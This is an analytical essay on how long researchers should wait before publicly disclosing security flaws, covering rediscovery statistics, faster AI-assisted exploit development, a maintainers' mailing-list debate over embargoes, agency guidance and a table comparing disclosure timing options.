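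*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported to the vendors of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the cryptography library OpenSSL. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of these flaws, with rates ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically. The revised count leaves out anyone who found a flaw but did not report it, so the true rate of independent discovery may be higher.

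The constant rate is a simplification. For Android and Chrome, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original report. One explanation is that some flaws are easy to find, so several people find them almost at once, while others are so obscure that nobody else ever does. Another is that people stop rediscovering a flaw once the vendor has fixed it. If the first explanation is right, someone else is most likely to find the flaw in the early weeks, so a researcher who spends them polishing a conference proposal before writing to the vendor is waiting when the risk is highest.

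Not every rediscovery leads to an attack. If only a fraction *q* of the people who find the flaw would misuse it, the chance that at least one such person has found it is 1 − exp(−*qT*/*m*). With *m* = 180 days and one finder in ten malicious, that chance is 18% after 351 days, compared with 86% if every finder were malicious. Nobody knows the real fraction, because malicious finders don't report the flaws they find.

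Telling the vendor early removes most of the risk, because the risk depends on how long the flaw stays unfixed rather than on when the paper appears. If the vendor hears on the first day and repairs the flaw in 30 days, the chance that someone else finds it before the repair is 15% with *m* = 180, even if the talk is a year away. A repair in four days, as with AgentForger, lowers that chance to about 2%.

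### Whether AI has shortened the time to rediscovery

The studies by Herr and colleagues and by Ablon and Bogart predate capable language models. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued in 2026 that such models have made the 90-day window obsolete. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions that Anand rejects: the finder is probably alone, anyone else who finds the flaw will take their time, the vendor has a head start on the patch, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a released patch into an attack.

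Anand reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free, and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. That is about one report every four days. If *m* were four days, there would be almost no chance of keeping a flaw secret for a month. But this flaw was easy to exploit, and Anand chose the example because it was striking. A flaw that only one researcher reported would not have made such a striking example.

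In another test, Anand used a language model to turn published security patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Ablon and Bogart had found a median of 22 days for developing an exploit from a newly found flaw. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a patch shows an attacker where to look and Anand's exploit could only put an application out of service, but exploit development has clearly become faster. Once a vendor has released a patch for an AI tool that people install, withholding the details until a conference talk in August gives users little protection from attackers who can study the patch, and mostly keeps users uninformed. This doesn't apply to a hosted chatbot, because outsiders never receive the patch.

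Anand's other evidence comes from Linux. In late April 2026, the team Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that gave attackers full control of nearly every version of Linux released since 2017. The team had found it with an AI scan that took about an hour. Attackers were using it within days. This shows how quickly attackers act after publication, but it isn't evidence of rediscovery, because Xint Code published the flaw itself.

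Dirty Frag, a week later, is better evidence. Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux so that they could prepare patches together. According to The Decoder, third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Copy Fail had probably drawn many people to that part of Linux, so Dirty Frag may have been unusually easy to rediscover. Still, even a five-day embargo was too long, so cutting a 90-day window to 30 would have made no difference.

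### The argument among open-source maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software were already debating the same problem on oss-security, a public mailing list. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, asked in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find such flaws too.

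Stanley was partly concerned about workload. The projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but Stanley wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams" because they were receiving so many reports. Handling a report privately means fewer people can help. Stanley also agreed with another participant that researchers who go public should at least use their AI to supply a possible patch.

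Several others went further. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that maintainers should treat flaws found with language models as already public. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which distributes Linux, supported this from experience at work, where independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, thought that embargoes "now play against security", and Renaud Allard replied that they had always been a poor idea. In May, Alan Coopersmith said that kernel maintainers and the makers of three programs that run the internet's address system apparently held similar views.

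The main critic, who posted as ROI AI from a company's sales address, argued that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones add time pressure and help attackers. ROI AI accepted that maintainers could develop a fix in public if they left out the sensitive details. It had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had told it that any were duplicates.

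Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer AI-generated reports, so their silence is weak evidence. The stronger reply was that working under an embargo slows the repair, and the delay has no benefit if someone else already has the flaw. This is convincing for a flaw that a common tool finds with a simple request, but less so for one that took an expert weeks of work with the same tool.

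Stanley's later summary of the replies includes a version of this objection: public language models were slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find the flaw with one amounted to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. Stanley noted that models might not stay slow, and settled on a moderate position of avoiding embargoes unless necessary and being careful about using public AI services to draft advisories or fixes for embargoed flaws.

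Nobody in this debate gave a rate from which to calculate *m*. Lang's duplicates and the failed Dirty Frag embargo make it hard to believe that 2,521 days is still a good estimate for widely used software. But they don't show whether 180 days is too high or too low for a flaw in a commercial chatbot, whose code outsiders can't scan.

Anand recommends that vendors treat critical flaws as emergencies and that researchers push for shorter windows. Stanley's experience shows that this advice is hard to follow. AI is also increasing the number of reports, and a small team can't treat all of them as emergencies.

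### What the security agencies advise

The July 2026 guide by CISA and four partner bodies states that "Long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk". It warns about leaks as well as rediscovery. Anyone who knows about a flaw can disclose it, even by accident, so an embargo with many participants is more likely to fail. This is a particular problem when a flaw affects several AI companies and the cloud services that host their models.

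The agencies advise vendors to state a time frame in their policies but don't recommend a number of days. The time frame may be a fixed period, a minimum, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation. Vendors and researchers should then adjust it together, for example to allow for testing a fix, and publish without undue delay. As TechInformed notes, the guide creates no new legal requirement. A researcher can use it as a good argument against waiting a year for a symposium, but a vendor with a half-tested fix can also use it to argue against keeping to the date of a talk.

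### Comparing the alternatives

A researcher planning a conference talk can report the flaw at once and then publish at the event, after a fixed window regardless of the event date, or when the fix is ready. The table compares these three options with reporting the flaw only a week before the talk. It assumes that the researcher finds the flaw 140 days before the talk, that *m* is 180 days, and that the vendor needs either 30 or 200 days to fix the flaw.

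| Arrangement | Repair time | Public learns of the flaw | Chance of rediscovery before fix or publication | Days public without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a week before the talk | 30 days | Day 140 | 54% | 23 |
| Report a week before the talk | 200 days | Day 140 | 54% | 193 |
| Report at once, publish at the talk | 30 days | Day 140 | 15% | 0 |
| Report at once, publish at the talk | 200 days | Day 140 | 54% | 60 |
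| Report at once, publish after 90 days | 30 days | Day 90 | 15% | 0 |
| Report at once, publish after 90 days | 200 days | Day 90 | 39% | 110 |
| Report at once, publish on fix | 30 days | Day 30 | 15% | 0 |
| Report at once, publish on fix | 200 days | Day 200 | 67% | 0 |

When the repair is quick, reporting at once matters far more than the choice of publication date. It cuts the chance of rediscovery from 54% to 15% under all three arrangements, which then differ only in how long users wait to hear about a flaw that has already been fixed. The wait is longest with the talk, which harms customers who need to check whether someone read their data, but much less than a late report would.

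If a repair is slow, publishing early reveals the attack to everyone before a fix exists, although it also lets customers switch the product off. Waiting for the fix avoids this, but it is then more likely than not that someone else will discover the flaw in the meantime.

The table also makes publication on fix look better than it is, because it assumes that vendors work equally fast without a deadline. The economic evidence and Project Zero's experience from the years when vendors chose the date both suggest that they work more slowly without one. A vendor might also fix a hosted product without announcing it. CISA and its partners advise against this, but the researcher may have no way of knowing that it has happened.

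A fix from one vendor doesn't necessarily protect another's customers. *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (2026) ran 54 published exploits against the built-in software of 566 models of router and camera. Of the 467 combinations of device and exploit that worked, 422 had never been disclosed. The study found that 181 models were still vulnerable with their latest software, and that more than a million such devices were on the internet. Publishing an exploit on any date would have exposed the owners of these devices, because nobody had told them or their vendors about the flaw. Researchers who find a prompt injection in one assistant could reduce the same risk by testing similar products before they publish.

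A fixed window keeps disclosures from bunching around an event, and its length can vary with severity, as Anthropic's will. Its weakness is that the researcher can extend it, while an event date is harder to move. A researcher dealing with a slow vendor might therefore use both, by reporting the flaw at once, publishing when the fix is out or the window ends, and treating the talk as the last possible date.

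The talk would then often describe a flaw that is already public, as much of Novee's talk did in 2026. Speakers who would have less new material left than Novee did will still have some reason to delay disclosure unless organisers stop counting an earlier advisory against them.
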